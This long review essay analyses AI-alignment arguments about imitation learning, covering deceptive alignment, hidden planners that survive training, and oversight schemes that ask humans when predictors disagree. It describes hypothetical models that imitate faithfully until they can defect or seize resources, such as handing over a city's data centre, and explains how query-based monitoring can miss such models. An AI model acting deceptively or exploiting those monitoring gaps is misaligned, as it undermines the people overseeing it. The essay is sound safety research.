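Hubinger and colleagues also note that a deceptive model has to keep looking for opportunities to defect, which takes computation that a robustly aligned model could use for the task. The extra computation might be small on complex tasks. A deceptive model might also have the advantage of being simpler, because it can infer the base objective from its surroundings instead of storing it. This advantage seems weaker for an imitator, because both a faithful model and a deceptive one need to be able to predict H, and both can pick up details about H from the question they are given.

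In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton also thinks the order of learning is crucial, but he is more hopeful. He identifies four properties a model must have before it can become deceptively aligned, including long-term goals and awareness of its own situation. He considers both very unlikely to appear in pre-training, when a language model learns to predict text. He also argues that the dangerous orders of learning are unlikely in the fine-tuning that follows. His claim about long-term goals seems more plausible than his claim about awareness, since a model can predict text about AI training better if it understands how training works.

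### Cohen and Hutter on the unlimited planner

Cohen returned to both arguments with Hutter. In their restatement of Krueger's argument, achieving something optimally is often a simpler idea than achieving it as a human would, so an imitator will sometimes find that the simplest description of a person's actions is that they are optimal. In a similar situation, it will then act optimally rather than as a human would, and the optimal way to achieve most things begins with taking control of humanity.

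Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all its data. Even if people happen to act optimally in a few contexts, the rule "act like a human, except in contexts A, B and C, where you act optimally" is more complicated than "act like a human" everywhere. Developers also couldn't accidentally build a dataset of only optimal actions, because people generally can't tell which actions are optimal.

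They also object that the argument relies on two ideas of competence. Competent people do sensible, high-quality work, which is why their behaviour looks close to optimal. But the argument's conclusion requires a kind of competence that involves seizing the world's resources just to be sure. No human has ever behaved like that, and even someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to tell apart from someone who behaves that way.

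This is convincing against an imitator that switches to optimal planning in special contexts. But the imitator in Krueger's original example uses one planning process in every context, with a bound missing. It needs no list of exceptions and may be simpler than the human's actual process. Against this version, Cohen and Hutter have to rely on the elimination argument from 2019, which depends on the records containing decisions that the bound affected.

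They consider a related worry, that a messy learner might settle on a wrong explanation because it is close to the right one. They answer that no training score rewards this, and that if a small change would give a better explanation, an advanced algorithm will probably make it. That is likely if the error affects the score and training runs long enough, but the argument doesn't cover errors that affect only situations outside the records.

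A commenter on the paper raised such a situation. Nobody has data on what people do when they suddenly gain the power to dominate everyone else, so it is speculative to claim that an accurate imitator would decline to use it. The commenter thought some people clearly would use it, but still considered imitation probably safe, mainly because it seemed unlikely to give an AI that much power. Cohen and Hutter partly answer this concern by arguing that very few people who gained total control would accept human extinction. Their argument doesn't rule out terrible outcomes short of extinction.

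Their reply also doesn't cover models that learn from rewards after learning to imitate. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, point out that all the leading language models are trained this way. Developers train these models to earn reward while penalizing their KL divergence from a base model that only predicts. The paper shows that the penalty doesn't reliably prevent bad behaviour, even if the base model is a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person.

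### Cohen and Hutter on the hidden planner

Cohen and Hutter begin their reply on deceptive alignment by noting that the 2019 paper argues only that it could happen. The paper's examples are agents that learn from reward. Hubinger has said that the analysis applies to any kind of training, but Cohen and Hutter object that examples about one algorithm are poor evidence about another. The objection is fair, so anyone who applies the argument to imitators has to explain where an imitator's long-range objectives would come from.

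Next, they question what the hidden planner would believe. Training shapes it only through the accuracy of the network's current prediction. It therefore doesn't need to think of itself as living in a world that continues after the next update, just as their attention director didn't need to think that its choices affect the Earth. They add that the planner couldn't find an answer to "what am I?" in physics. Planning programs work well without any view of which part of the world they are.

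The point about identity isn't a serious problem for Hubinger and colleagues. They had already said in a footnote that the agent needn't regard itself as the same agent after an update. It could learn how updates affect its successors and care about what those successors achieve. The point about a lasting world is stronger, but it applies best to a planner that exists only to manage the network's computation. Krueger's planner starts as a copy of human planning, and humans make plans about a world that continues.

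The last reply is that a hidden planner couldn't protect itself from training. Cohen and Hutter divide a deceptive network into a subimitator, which predicts what the person would do, and a subagent, which has its own goal and decides whether to pass on the subimitator's answer. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to output yes every time, and they write that "A rock could do that." Training should gradually replace the subagent with a constant yes or put its parameters to better use, such as detecting exceptions that the subimitator misses. The subagent can't prevent this through its choice of outputs, because anything other than yes would lower the score and lead to bigger changes.

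How strong is this pressure? Let h be the probability that the subimitator gives to H's recorded answer, and g the probability that the subagent passes the subimitator's answer on. If the subagent's own answers never match H's, the network gives the recorded answer a probability of gh. Suppose one parameter, z, sets g through a common S-shaped curve, g = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss, in nats, is −ln(gh), and its slope with respect to z is

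−(1 − g)

The slope's size is 0.5 for a subagent that says yes half the time and 500,000 times smaller for one that refuses once in a million times. So a subagent that behaves almost perfectly gets almost no direct correction, as Hubinger and colleagues' account of crystallization suggests.

Many training methods also put indirect pressure on unused parameters by shrinking every parameter slightly at each step, unless fitting the data offsets the shrinkage. At a rate of one part in 100,000 per step, a parameter that doesn't help fit the data falls to about 37 percent of its original size after 100,000 steps. Cohen and Hutter are therefore probably right that a separate, idle subagent would shrink away if training lasted long enough.

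But the network might predict H's plans with the same machinery it uses to pursue its own goal, in which case training it to imitate H accurately would preserve that machinery. Cohen and Hutter think their argument still holds. They compare a network with these shared parameters to one that learns to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists behind recordings. If developers stop training that network on recordings, it will gradually lose the ability to recognize the artists. The part of the network that decides whether to imitate H should likewise decay, because always imitating H would work just as well.

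That is plausible, but it leaves open how quickly the decay happens and whether it finishes before developers stop training. Cohen and Hutter concede that theirs is "not a knockdown argument" and that it depends on the network's design, which nobody can know for future systems. *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes its analysis of which outcome occurs as speculative.

Developers may not have to settle this question if they can limit what a hidden planner is able to do. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* proposes an imitator that asks for help whenever plausible models of the person predict different actions.

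## Testing untrusted predictors against real people, 2018 to 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky had already discussed asking a person whenever predictors disagree. This approach appeals to developers who can't tell what a predictor is computing, because they don't have to know in advance which predictor to trust. They need at least one faithful predictor among many, and a real person to settle the disagreements.

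### A million predictors

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky describes the scheme as he remembered it. Developers train a million powerful predictors, varied enough that at least one happens to have faithful prediction as its only goal. They look for cases where the predictions differ, ask a real person what to do in those cases, and discard the predictors that were wrong.

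The scheme is meant to work even if a bad predictor behaves perfectly for years. In the transit example, the strategic and faithful predictors first disagree on question 10,001, about handing over the city's data centre. The developers can then pause the system and ask H the question before the city acts.

Running a million predictors would cause the millionfold slowdown that both men considered unacceptable. Christiano thought developers might avoid most of it by representing the predictors implicitly, without running each one separately, or by some form of distillation. He had offered the ensemble as one of three possible ways to train a reliable system, not as a necessary part of amplification.

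Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could compare the predictors properly. There are so many possible text messages, even short ones, that the exact message a person writes is always very improbable, and no predictor can list them all with their probabilities. He could see how to run the comparison only on a machine more powerful than any ordinary computer, though he acknowledged that he might be missing a mathematical trick. Predicting one character at a time removes part of this difficulty, because a list of possible next characters might have only 100 entries. Developers could then compare the predictors' lists at each character as the system writes a message, but they still couldn't check every message it might have written instead.

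### Fourteen million days of thought

Yudkowsky then estimated how many questions the scheme would need if the comparison were possible. Suppose an amplified system sends a quadrillion messages, and an attacker could corrupt its final output through any of a billion of them. If a bad predictor assigned a one-in-a-million probability to a message of its own choosing in each of those places, it would corrupt about 1,000 messages every time the system ran.

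Since probabilities add up to 1, the bad predictor has to take that millionth from the other messages. If an honest predictor gives the person's real message a probability of p, the bad one gives it 0.999999p. One test in a vulnerable place therefore changes the bad predictor's odds by log₂(999,999/1,000,000), which is a loss of about 0.0000014 bits. After n tests, its odds against the honest predictor have fallen to

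(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

times their starting value. A million tests reduce the odds by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Seven million reduce them by a factor of about 1,100, which Yudkowsky rounded to 1,000.

His final figure is twice as high because bad predictors can gamble. Suppose the person makes ten choices that are as unpredictable as coin flips. A good predictor gives each option a probability of 1/2. A gambling predictor gives one option a probability of 1 each time, which doubles its odds relative to the good predictor if it is right and eliminates it if it is wrong. If a million gambling predictors spread their guesses evenly over the 1,024 possible sequences, about 1,000 of them get all ten choices right, and each of these leads the good predictor by 1,024 to 1. The developers need seven million tests to cancel that lead and another seven million to put each of these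 predictors behind by 1,000 to 1.

Even 14 million tests may be too few. Each lucky gambler would have far less weight than the honest predictor, but a thousand of them together would still have more than four-fifths of its weight. The developers would need about 21 million tests to give the honest predictor 1,000 times the weight of the whole group.

Each test requires a person to think for a day, so 14 million tests would take one person about 38,000 years. If the developers could find only the 100 trustworthy people that Yudkowsky hoped for, each would have to work for nearly 400 years. He recalled Christiano saying that a gigantic government project could take millions of samples, but he suspected that the developers would need 14 million for each bad predictor. He would be right if every bad predictor corrupted different messages, because a test on one message cannot expose a predictor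 that is honest on that message. A million bad predictors would then require 14 trillion days of work, or almost five years from everyone on Earth.

In a reply that MIRI published with the critique, Christiano said that a constant number of samples per bad predictor would probably be enough under plausible assumptions, but he didn't give a method. He called it a tricky mathematical problem, but not a very scary one compared with the others they faced. By then he had become pessimistic about implicit ensembles, partly because he thought a million predictors wouldn't be enough. For instance, if training produces a faithful predictor only once in a billion attempts, a million attempts have a 0.1 percent chance of producing one.

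Yudkowsky considered imperfect copies an even bigger problem, and saw no obvious way to run the scheme with them. Suppose the only honest predictor is slightly inaccurate and loses 0.1 bits on each test. A bad predictor that copies the person perfectly, except for the millionth it diverts, loses far less. After 100 tests, the honest predictor is behind by about 1,000 to 1, so the developers discard it and keep the bad one.

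He also considered adversarial training, with another AI judging the predictions. The judge would have to be trustworthy and at least as smart as the predictors, and finding one seemed to him no easier than finding a trustworthy predictor. After five more minutes of thought, he thought he might see an adversarial method that needed fewer samples, but he expected it would also fail with imperfect copies. Christiano thought they could probably solve this too, because in his experience problems of this kind are either impossible or much easier than most alignment work.

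### Asking when there is something to learn

In 2019, Cohen proposed a more selective rule for his plan to imitate households of people. His imitator is a Bayesian predictor, which weights models of the household by their simplicity and the accuracy of their past predictions. Before each action, the imitator calculates how much it expects to learn from seeing what the people would do. If this exceeds a threshold ε, the people choose the action and the imitator updates its weights. Otherwise, the imitator chooses the action using the weighted average of the models' predictions.

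The rule distinguishes ignorance about a person from randomness in the person's choices. If every plausible model predicts that H will answer a question by tossing a coin, the answer can't help the imitator choose between the models, so it doesn't query H. If models with half the total weight assign probability 1 to "yes" and the rest assign probability 1 to "no", the answer provides one bit of information about which models are right.

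To see what the rule guarantees, let w(m) be the weight of model m and Q the average prediction. The expected information gain is

G = Σ w(m) · KL(m‖Q)

where the sum runs over all the models. No term in the sum is negative, so the term for the true model, H, can't be larger than the whole. If G is at most ε, then

w(H) · KL(H‖Q) ≤ G ≤ ε, and so KL(H‖Q) ≤ ε / w(H)

Suppose ε is 0.001 bits. If the true model has half the weight, the imitator's prediction is within 0.002 bits of the person's actual behaviour, which is excellent. If it has a millionth of the weight, the limit is 1,000 bits, which allows almost any prediction.

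This weakness could matter in practice. Suppose the faithful model has a millionth of the weight and the strategic model has the rest. On question 10,001, the faithful model assigns probability 1 to H refusing to hand over the data centre, and the strategic model assigns probability 1 to H agreeing. The imitator's combined prediction is almost certain agreement, so the expected information from H's answer is only about 0.00002 bits. The imitator therefore doesn't query H, and it recommends the handover.

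A lower threshold would catch this case but would take more of the household's time. By the imitator's own estimate, the total it can expect to learn is at most its initial uncertainty about which model is right. If that uncertainty is 1,000 bits and it learns at least 0.001 bits per question on average, the expected number of questions is at most a million. To guarantee a limit of 0.01 bits for a true model with a millionth of the weight, the threshold ε would have to be 0.00000001 bits, which would raise the limit on expected questions to 100 billion.

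Dai asked whether the imitator also updates its weights when it chooses its own actions. It doesn't, so, as he pointed out, one answer might come from a model in which the weather is good and the next from a model in which it is bad. Cohen proposed drawing one model at random and keeping it until the next time a person steps in. This keeps the answers consistent until then, although answers before a person's turn can still conflict with those after it. But instead of supplying one scattered answer in a thousand, a bad model with a thousandth of the weight would occasionally control a long series of decisions.

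Dai also asked what would happen if the imitator worked much faster than people, so that they couldn't read everything it had read before taking over. Cohen withdrew his suggestion that the imitator could learn new skills from a textbook. But he thought it could still do other tasks competently even if people had time to review only about its last 100 actions and observations. Developers could also stop asking people to take over and put the imitator to work once it had little uncertainty left.

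Dai compared the rule with choosing at random which questions people should answer, a method Christiano had described. Random checks don't require an estimate of what the imitator would learn, but they are unlikely to catch a rare betrayal. If people check 1 percent of decisions and a predictor betrays them in one decision out of a billion, they have a 1 percent chance of checking that decision.

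Cohen accepted that nobody could calculate the expected information gain exactly, and that it is not obvious how to extract uncertainty from ordinary neural networks. He argued that an approximation would make the imitator less efficient but not unsafe. That is true if the approximation makes the imitator ask too often, but if the approximation misses a disagreement between plausible models, the imitator will act when it should have asked.

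He also thought the rule could improve on HCH. As amplification proceeds, the real person mostly manages assistants and may never again demonstrate a simpler task, such as making a good spreadsheet. An imitator that asks for a demonstration whenever it would learn enough from one could still ask to see that task done.

### Using the lowest probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) replaces the average prediction with a more cautious rule. Its imitator uses only a top set of models. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person.

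On question 10,001, with α set to one in 100 million, the faithful model's weight of one in a million is enough to put it in the top set. The faithful model gives the handover a probability of zero, and the strategic model gives a refusal a probability of zero. The imitator uses the lower of the two models' probabilities for each answer, so it gives both answers zero and is certain to ask H. If α were one in a thousand, the faithful model would not be in the top set and the imitator would recommend the handover.

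The rule also deals well with Yudkowsky's bad predictors, which were hard to discard because each diverted only a millionth of its probability. If such a predictor takes that millionth evenly from all the other messages, the imitator gives the predictor's chosen message a probability of about zero and asks a person one time in a million. Over a billion vulnerable messages, it would ask about 1,000 questions instead of 14 million. The bad predictor keeps nearly all its weight, which does no harm as long as an honest model stays in the top set. Many bad predictors could still make the imitator ask people more often by taking their probability from different messages.

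Earlier mathematical work on imitation assumed a world that restarts, in which a driving program that crashes gets a new car. Cohen and colleagues study a setting that never resets, and give the example of a software company's sales representative, who can't restart a relationship with a client. The behaviour of the person being imitated can depend on everything that has happened so far. The imitator has no separate training phase and learns as it works.

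### What the theorem guarantees

The main assumption is that the imitator's list of models includes an exact model of the person, with some starting weight w above zero. The list may be infinite if it is countable, like the list of all computer programs. The chance that the exact model ever drops out of the top set is then at most α/w. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, this chance is at most 1 percent.

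The second result limits how often the imitator asks. If θ is its probability of asking at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, then the expected value of the sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A · (24/w + 12) / α³

Since this limit is finite, the imitator's questions must become rarer over time, though they may never stop completely. But with the same w and α and only two possible actions, the sum can reach about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. An imitator that makes one decision per second could therefore keep a 10 percent chance of asking at each decision for about 150 billion years.

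The remaining results concern what happens in the world, and they assume fairness, meaning that the environment and the person respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues show that the KL divergence from imitator to person grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average per step falls towards zero. Measuring the divergence in this direction, which is the reverse of the one used in ordinary imitation training, heavily penalizes the errors that matter most for safety.

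According to the final theorem, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in control stays unlikely with the imitator in control. To see why, suppose the person would take a certain action with probability p. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator chooses that action by itself with probability at most p. It asks the person with probability θ, and the person then takes the action with probability p. The total is at most (1 + θ)p. Over 100 decisions with at most a 1 percent chance of asking each time, the probability of any sequence of events can grow by a factor of at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7.

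The theorem doesn't assume that anyone knows θ in advance, so its bounds are much weaker. With the values of w, α and A used above and 1,000 decisions, it rules nothing out unless the person's own chance of causing the event is below one in a number with several million digits. It is more useful for things the person would certainly never do, because the imitator can do them only if the true model drops out of the top set, and the chance of that is at most 1 percent.

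Cohen and colleagues argue that rare events deserve this attention because people keep devastating ones very unlikely. An increase in probability from 1 to 2 percent is much less worrying than one from one in a billion to 1 percent. Earlier results relied on the assumption that there was a limit to how bad an outcome could be, so they couldn't reflect this difference.

### The travel agent

A small simulation suggests that the imitator can do much better than its worst-case limits. In the simulation, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. The imitator considers every combination of these probabilities, which gives 531,441 models. A client quits if the recommendations clearly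 stop matching their tastes.

After 1,000 steps in one run, the models in the top set assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to a particular recommendation for the second client. The imitator used the lowest, 0.11. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it referred an average of about 487 requests per run to the travel agent, and no client quit. Clients made requests on about three-eighths of the steps, so she handled about 4 percent of the requests herself.

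The simulation strongly favours the imitator. One of the imitator's models is exactly right, and the wrong ones differ from the travel agent in ways that show up in ordinary requests. The simulation includes no model that behaves perfectly for years and then acts against her.

### Predictors that wait their turn

Such models are the hard case for the theorem. Cohen and colleagues describe an extreme version in which many models of similar weight agree with the person almost all the time, but one is wrong at the first step, another at the second, and so on. Suppose there are a million of these. The imitator can't tell in advance which model is wrong at a given step, so it has to ask the person every time. Each answer eliminates one model and barely increases the weight of the true one. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the person for the first 1,000 steps to increase the true model's weight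 before relying on the imitator, but in this case the weight would hardly change.

Christiano's guess is correct in this example, since one question is enough to eliminate each bad predictor. But the number of bad predictors may be huge. If the exact model of H is a program of 1,000 bits, its starting weight w might be about one in 10³⁰¹, so there could be about 10³⁰¹ equally simple rivals. In ordinary Bayesian prediction, the limit on total error grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, which here is about 1,000 bits. The limit on how many questions the cautious imitator asks grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w, because α has to be smaller than w. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

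A simplicity prior helps if most of these rivals take longer to describe than H does. They may, since exceptions make an explanation more complicated, as Cohen and Hutter later argued. But the agents Christiano imagined inside the universal prior could belong to programs shorter than the honest one. The cautious imitator can tolerate this if the difference is moderate. If the agents' program is 20 bits shorter, the honest model still has about a millionth of the weight, and a small enough α keeps it in the top set. The agents then can't make the imitator do anything the person wouldn't do, but they can make it ask for help very often.

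The developers have to choose α without knowing w. The true model may never enter the top set if α is too high, while the imitator considers too many models and constantly queries the human if it is too low. Cohen and colleagues can't offer general guidance, because the right value depends on how the developers assign the starting weights.

### When no model is exact

The assumption that one model is exactly right is a larger problem. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no computer model of a person will match the person exactly. They think it plausible that the imitator would still be safe if the closest model assigned bad events a low probability, but they leave this for later research.

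Yudkowsky had raised nearly the same difficulty in 2018. Suppose the best honest model loses 0.1 bits each time the person answers, while a treacherous model predicts almost perfectly until it has a chance to betray. If they start with equal weight and α is one in 100 million, the honest model drops out of the top set after about 270 questions. The imitator then has no honest model to compare with the treacherous one, so it may act without asking just when it most needs help. The theorem improves on the original ensemble by making small betrayals easy to block, but it doesn't solve the problem of imperfect copies.

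Fairness may also fail with real people. A planner who hears from the system only when its models disagree could guess that something unusual has happened and take extra care. Her answers might improve, but they would no longer show what she would have done if she had been in charge the whole time. In later rounds of amplification, the system would have to consult H together with a large team of assistants. This takes longer, and assistants with a hidden aim could corrupt the answer.

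A neural network doesn't contain a weighted list of models, but developers can approximate one by training several networks and asking a person when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which this approach made the imitator more robust, though in a setting that restarts. However, a few networks trained by the same method on the same records might all develop the same hidden flaw. They would then agree on the wrong answer, and nobody would ask H.

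## Whether the predictor's goals or the person's goals drive the output, 2021 to 2026

Comparing predictors can't reveal a flaw they all share, so an imitator's safety still depends on why it gives the person's answers. This question became more pressing as language models, which learn to predict human text, became the leading imitators. A model might give the person's answers because it thinks roughly as that person does, or because it has an aim of its own that accurate imitation happens to serve.

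### Copies of Bob

*A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (Hubinger, posting as evhub, 2021) outlined a plan for aligning AI built with ordinary machine learning. In the comments, Edouard Harris restated the dispute through the example of Bob, an intelligent and trustworthy man. If people could copy Bob's brain into software and run it a million times faster, he would have a million years of thinking time to find a way to remove the danger from other AI projects. Nobody can copy his brain, but developers could train a model on his actions and hope that it would be as trustworthy as Bob.

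Harris guessed that Yudkowsky's main objection would be that nobody is trustworthy enough to be Bob. Yudkowsky replied that he was more worried about the copy of Bob. He thought something else would end the world many years before developers had a copy good enough to do the work of an army of Bobs, and that worse copies would kill everyone if they did work on that scale. He thought even the real Bob would break down if put through something complicated enough, though he expected schemes like HCH to fail long before that.

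By 2021 Hubinger, one of the main researchers on amplification, agreed with this as a criticism of plain imitation. He wrote that a model that merely behaves like Bob is clearly unsafe to amplify and "probably not even a safe model to train in the first place". He expected such training to produce a mesa-optimizer with some other objective that happened to lead to Bob-like behaviour.

### An optimizer that cares only about its next answer

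Hubinger wanted to train a model that was trying to give the answer HCH would give, with Bob as the human. This aim isn't safe in itself, because most agents with this aim would seek more computing power to imitate better. He therefore wanted the objective to cover only the model's next action, regardless of that action's effects on the world. This is the myopia he had recommended before.

Suppose the transit system will receive 1,000 questions and can match HCH's answer half the time. With the city's data centre, it could match 90 percent of the time. An imitator that maximises matches over the whole series would recommend handing over the data centre on the first question, even though HCH would not. It would lose that match but could then expect about 899 matches instead of 500. A myopic imitator considers only the first question. It would not recommend the handover, because that has no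 chance of a match, while trying to answer as HCH would has a 50 percent chance.

The myopic imitator can still reason about the distant future. If HCH would answer with a ten-year transit plan, the imitator has to work out what that plan contains. But its only goal is to match HCH's answer, whether or not anyone carries out the plan.

The model's concept of what counts as its own action must also stay fixed as it learns more about the world. Hubinger called this a robust Cartesian boundary. The model must not build other agents that lack its restraint, or change itself into a different kind of agent. Hubinger thought these problems were solvable and cited a decision rule called LCDT as proof that such an optimizer was possible. But LCDT requires a built-in definition of an agent, which made it less simple than he wanted.

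Yudkowsky compared this first step to belling the cat, and the rest of the plan to what the mice would do afterwards. Designing a useful nanosystem, for example, means choosing something for its effects over hours and days, so some part of the system designing it has to plan that far ahead. John Wentworth suggested that imitating HCH would only move the long-term planning into HCH, which would then be dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough.

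Another commenter, dxu, tried to extend Yudkowsky's reasoning into a dilemma. If HCH would sometimes deceive people, a faithful imitation would too, and an imitation too rough to reproduce the deception would probably also be too rough to reproduce the planning that makes HCH useful. Hubinger answered that developers should imitate something that doesn't deceive, and that they would need an imitation only because HCH takes too much computation to run directly. He conceded that HCH probably couldn't do a task like designing the nanosystem, and suggested more powerful targets that he thought a myopic model could still pursue safely. One was to output the hypothesis that best combines HCH's initial confidence in it with its fit to the data.

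Hubinger's answer works if HCH itself is safe, but it only describes the model developers should aim for. He treated how to get that model as a separate problem. Imitation training alone doesn't solve it, because the imitator that counts matches over the whole series scores exactly as well as the myopic one until it can gain matches overall by giving one up.

### Upstream and downstream optimizers

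Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) responds to a long list of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting disaster. Christiano agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity. In the discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that people can certainly train powerful systems by having them imitate human thoughts, but he thought that in the limit this just produces a powerful mesa-optimizer that figures out how to imitate people. Christiano answered that what matters is whether a misaligned mesa-optimizer appears before or after superhuman behaviour.

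He distinguished two ways an imitator can contain an optimizer. An upstream optimizer pursues some objective and produces human-like output as a means to it. A downstream optimizer optimizes only because it is imitating someone who does. He expected most real systems to be messier than either extreme.

Suppose H is planning bus routes and hasn't read an engineer's report that a bridge is unsafe, but both kinds of model have. A downstream model that has picked up H's concern for the riders may act on it using everything it knows, and send the buses another way. An upstream model whose goal is to predict H accurately sends the buses across the bridge, because it infers that H doesn't know about the danger.

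Training could favour the upstream model here. If the records show that H used the bridge, a downstream model that gave that choice a probability of 0.1 loses about 3.3 bits, while an upstream model that gave it 0.9 loses about 0.15 bits. The downstream model can avoid the larger loss only by also learning to ignore what H doesn't know.

Sending buses across an unsafe bridge isn't an attempt to take over. To attempt that, an upstream optimizer needs an aim that extends beyond its current answer, like the imitator's aim of using the data centre to improve its later matches. Hubinger's myopic imitator would be an upstream optimizer without such an aim.

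The order matters because developers could use superhuman imitators to work on alignment. If downstream optimizers become superhuman first, developers would have helpers with roughly human aims before they had to deal with misaligned upstream optimizers. The helpers might work against the developers if upstream optimizers became superhuman first.

One reader thought the order was obvious, since a system must be an optimizer before it can do anything superhuman. The reply was that the system could be superhuman by running a less capable person's thinking very fast, or by imitating people who have help. Another reader thought the distinction was unnecessary, because an imitation of an optimizer is still an optimizer, and the real issue is how the model behaves in new situations. That is the issue for safety, but the distinction gives a reason to expect the upstream and downstream models to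 behave differently. In the bridge example, more information makes the downstream model a better planner and the upstream model a better predictor of H's mistakes.

Christiano thought the language models of 2022 strongly appeared to be downstream optimizers. It was much easier to get them to optimize by having them imitate a person working through a problem than by giving them text they could predict only by solving the problem. He took each stronger model of this kind as weak evidence that the change to upstream optimization would come later. He thought 50 percent was a more reasonable starting point than Yudkowsky's confidence, and that Yudkowsky needed to argue for anything higher.

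A model that is still downstream is only weak evidence that the change will come late. Suppose that people who expect an early change give the next model an 80 percent chance of still being downstream, while people who expect a late change give it 95 percent. One such model multiplies the odds of a late change by about 1.2, and five in a row multiply them by about 2.4.

Another commenter gave a reason to expect the change. A direct description of a human brain is very long, so a simplicity prior gives it little weight. A good enough reasoner could infer much about the brain from the brain's surroundings, including its evolutionary history, and the commenter thought that only an agent could reason this well. The prior might then favour an agent that works out how to imitate a person over a direct description of the person's brain. The commenter didn't believe that language models had become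 such agents, but couldn't name a task that would show when they had.

A critic replied that ways of turning computation into intelligence tend to be simple to describe but slow to run. Since a network uses much less computation for each answer than developers use to train it, it may not have enough to run such an agent. The commenter expected the agent to add little to the computation needed to emulate a brain. Without a task that would reveal the change, both views are hard to test.

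### A harder task than being human

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a writer can require more intelligence than being that writer. He was responding to people who had argued that a model trained on human text, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, couldn't become smarter than the people who wrote the text.

One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. As in Taylor's example about scoring imitators, writing the page is easy, but a model that predicts it from left to right has to factor the product.

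Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. Someone writing the results section of a scientific paper already knows how the experiment turned out, but a model has to predict the outcome. Writers may also spend hours on a passage, while a network has a fixed number of steps in which to predict each word. Even nonsense can be hard to predict, since someone inventing words can say anything. A model that gives their next word, "mongo", a probability of 20 percent must have learned a great deal about how they think.

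Yudkowsky compared the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess their mistakes. She can make the same mistakes on stage without being prone to them herself. In Christiano's terms, her intelligence is upstream of the performance. Yudkowsky concluded that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do, because their task is different from being human, and harder.

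A commenter objected that being human has no upper limit of difficulty either, because brains partly work by predicting what their senses will report, and doing that perfectly would be about as hard as predicting all text. Yudkowsky agreed that the tasks don't differ in this way if both are solved perfectly, but said he had meant only to rebut the claim that a model can't exceed the abilities of the people it imitates. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* added that if the point is that GPTs will think differently, it matters that their task is different, not whether it is harder.

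Another commenter doubted that real networks could become such good predictors, and argued that even if they did, they would still use that ability to predict text. On this view, a message that manipulated people into giving up control of the world would be a prediction error, since no human source would have written it. Someone replied that this assumes the model does what its developers tried to train it to do.

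Yudkowsky's narrower claim is right, so developers can't assume that an imitator is no more capable than the people it copies. But a system can be superhuman at predicting what a person will write without having any goal beyond the current prediction, so its skill doesn't tell us whether it has other goals.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued from a broader premise, that AI systems built with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour in training. One of their main comparisons is again with natural selection. A possible counterargument is that language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so human-like concepts are available to shape their preferences, while natural selection had nothing similar to draw on. This weakens the comparison,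 but a model could use those concepts to predict people without adopting their preferences, as the actress does.

### An imitator that nobody would mistake for a person

Cohen and Hutter's general argument, published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, is that an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, and so probably won't take control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation in two ways, and anyone could easily tell it from a human.

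Cohen and Hutter add that imitation training directs powerful optimization at the safe target of being indistinguishable from humans. They think anyone who predicts catastrophe should therefore have to justify every step in the scenario that leads to it.

The general argument is a good reason to expect an ordinary imitator to be safe. But an imitation can be very good on average and still fail on one crucial occasion, as it would if a model betrayed people once in a billion decisions. So the argument doesn't rule out an upstream optimizer that imitates people until it has a chance to take control. To rule that out, Cohen and Hutter need their separate replies about where a hidden aim would come from and whether it would survive training.

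One of these replies concerns a short comment that Yudkowsky posted on Twitter in January 2023, about three months before *GPTs are Predictors*. He wrote that a system that can simulate a human doing mathematics or reasoning about how to reach a goal must contain the ability to do those things. Cohen and Hutter turn this into an argument that a planning routine inside the imitator would find that controlling people is the best way to reach its goal, and would then try to control them.

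They answer first, much as they answered Krueger, that imitation requires only human planning. Someone would have to explain why simulating a planner that uses every available resource helps to predict events on Earth. *GPTs are Predictors* partly explains why a predictor would need great intelligence, because some human text is extremely hard to predict. But that difficulty doesn't explain why the predictor would need great ambition.

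Their second answer is that computing a plan doesn't carry it out. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose it plans how to manufacture computers by typing emails and using a bank account. The result is a list of keystrokes in the memory of the machine running the routine, and nobody manufactures anything unless something sends the emails. The plan would take effect immediately if the possible actions were changes to that memory, but imitating a person doesn't require that kind of planning.

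This is convincing for a plan that the network computes and then discards. It is less reassuring when the network outputs the plan, because developers now connect language models to email, web browsers and programming tools, where the keystrokes take effect. Any protection then has to come from the first answer, that the plan is one a human would make.

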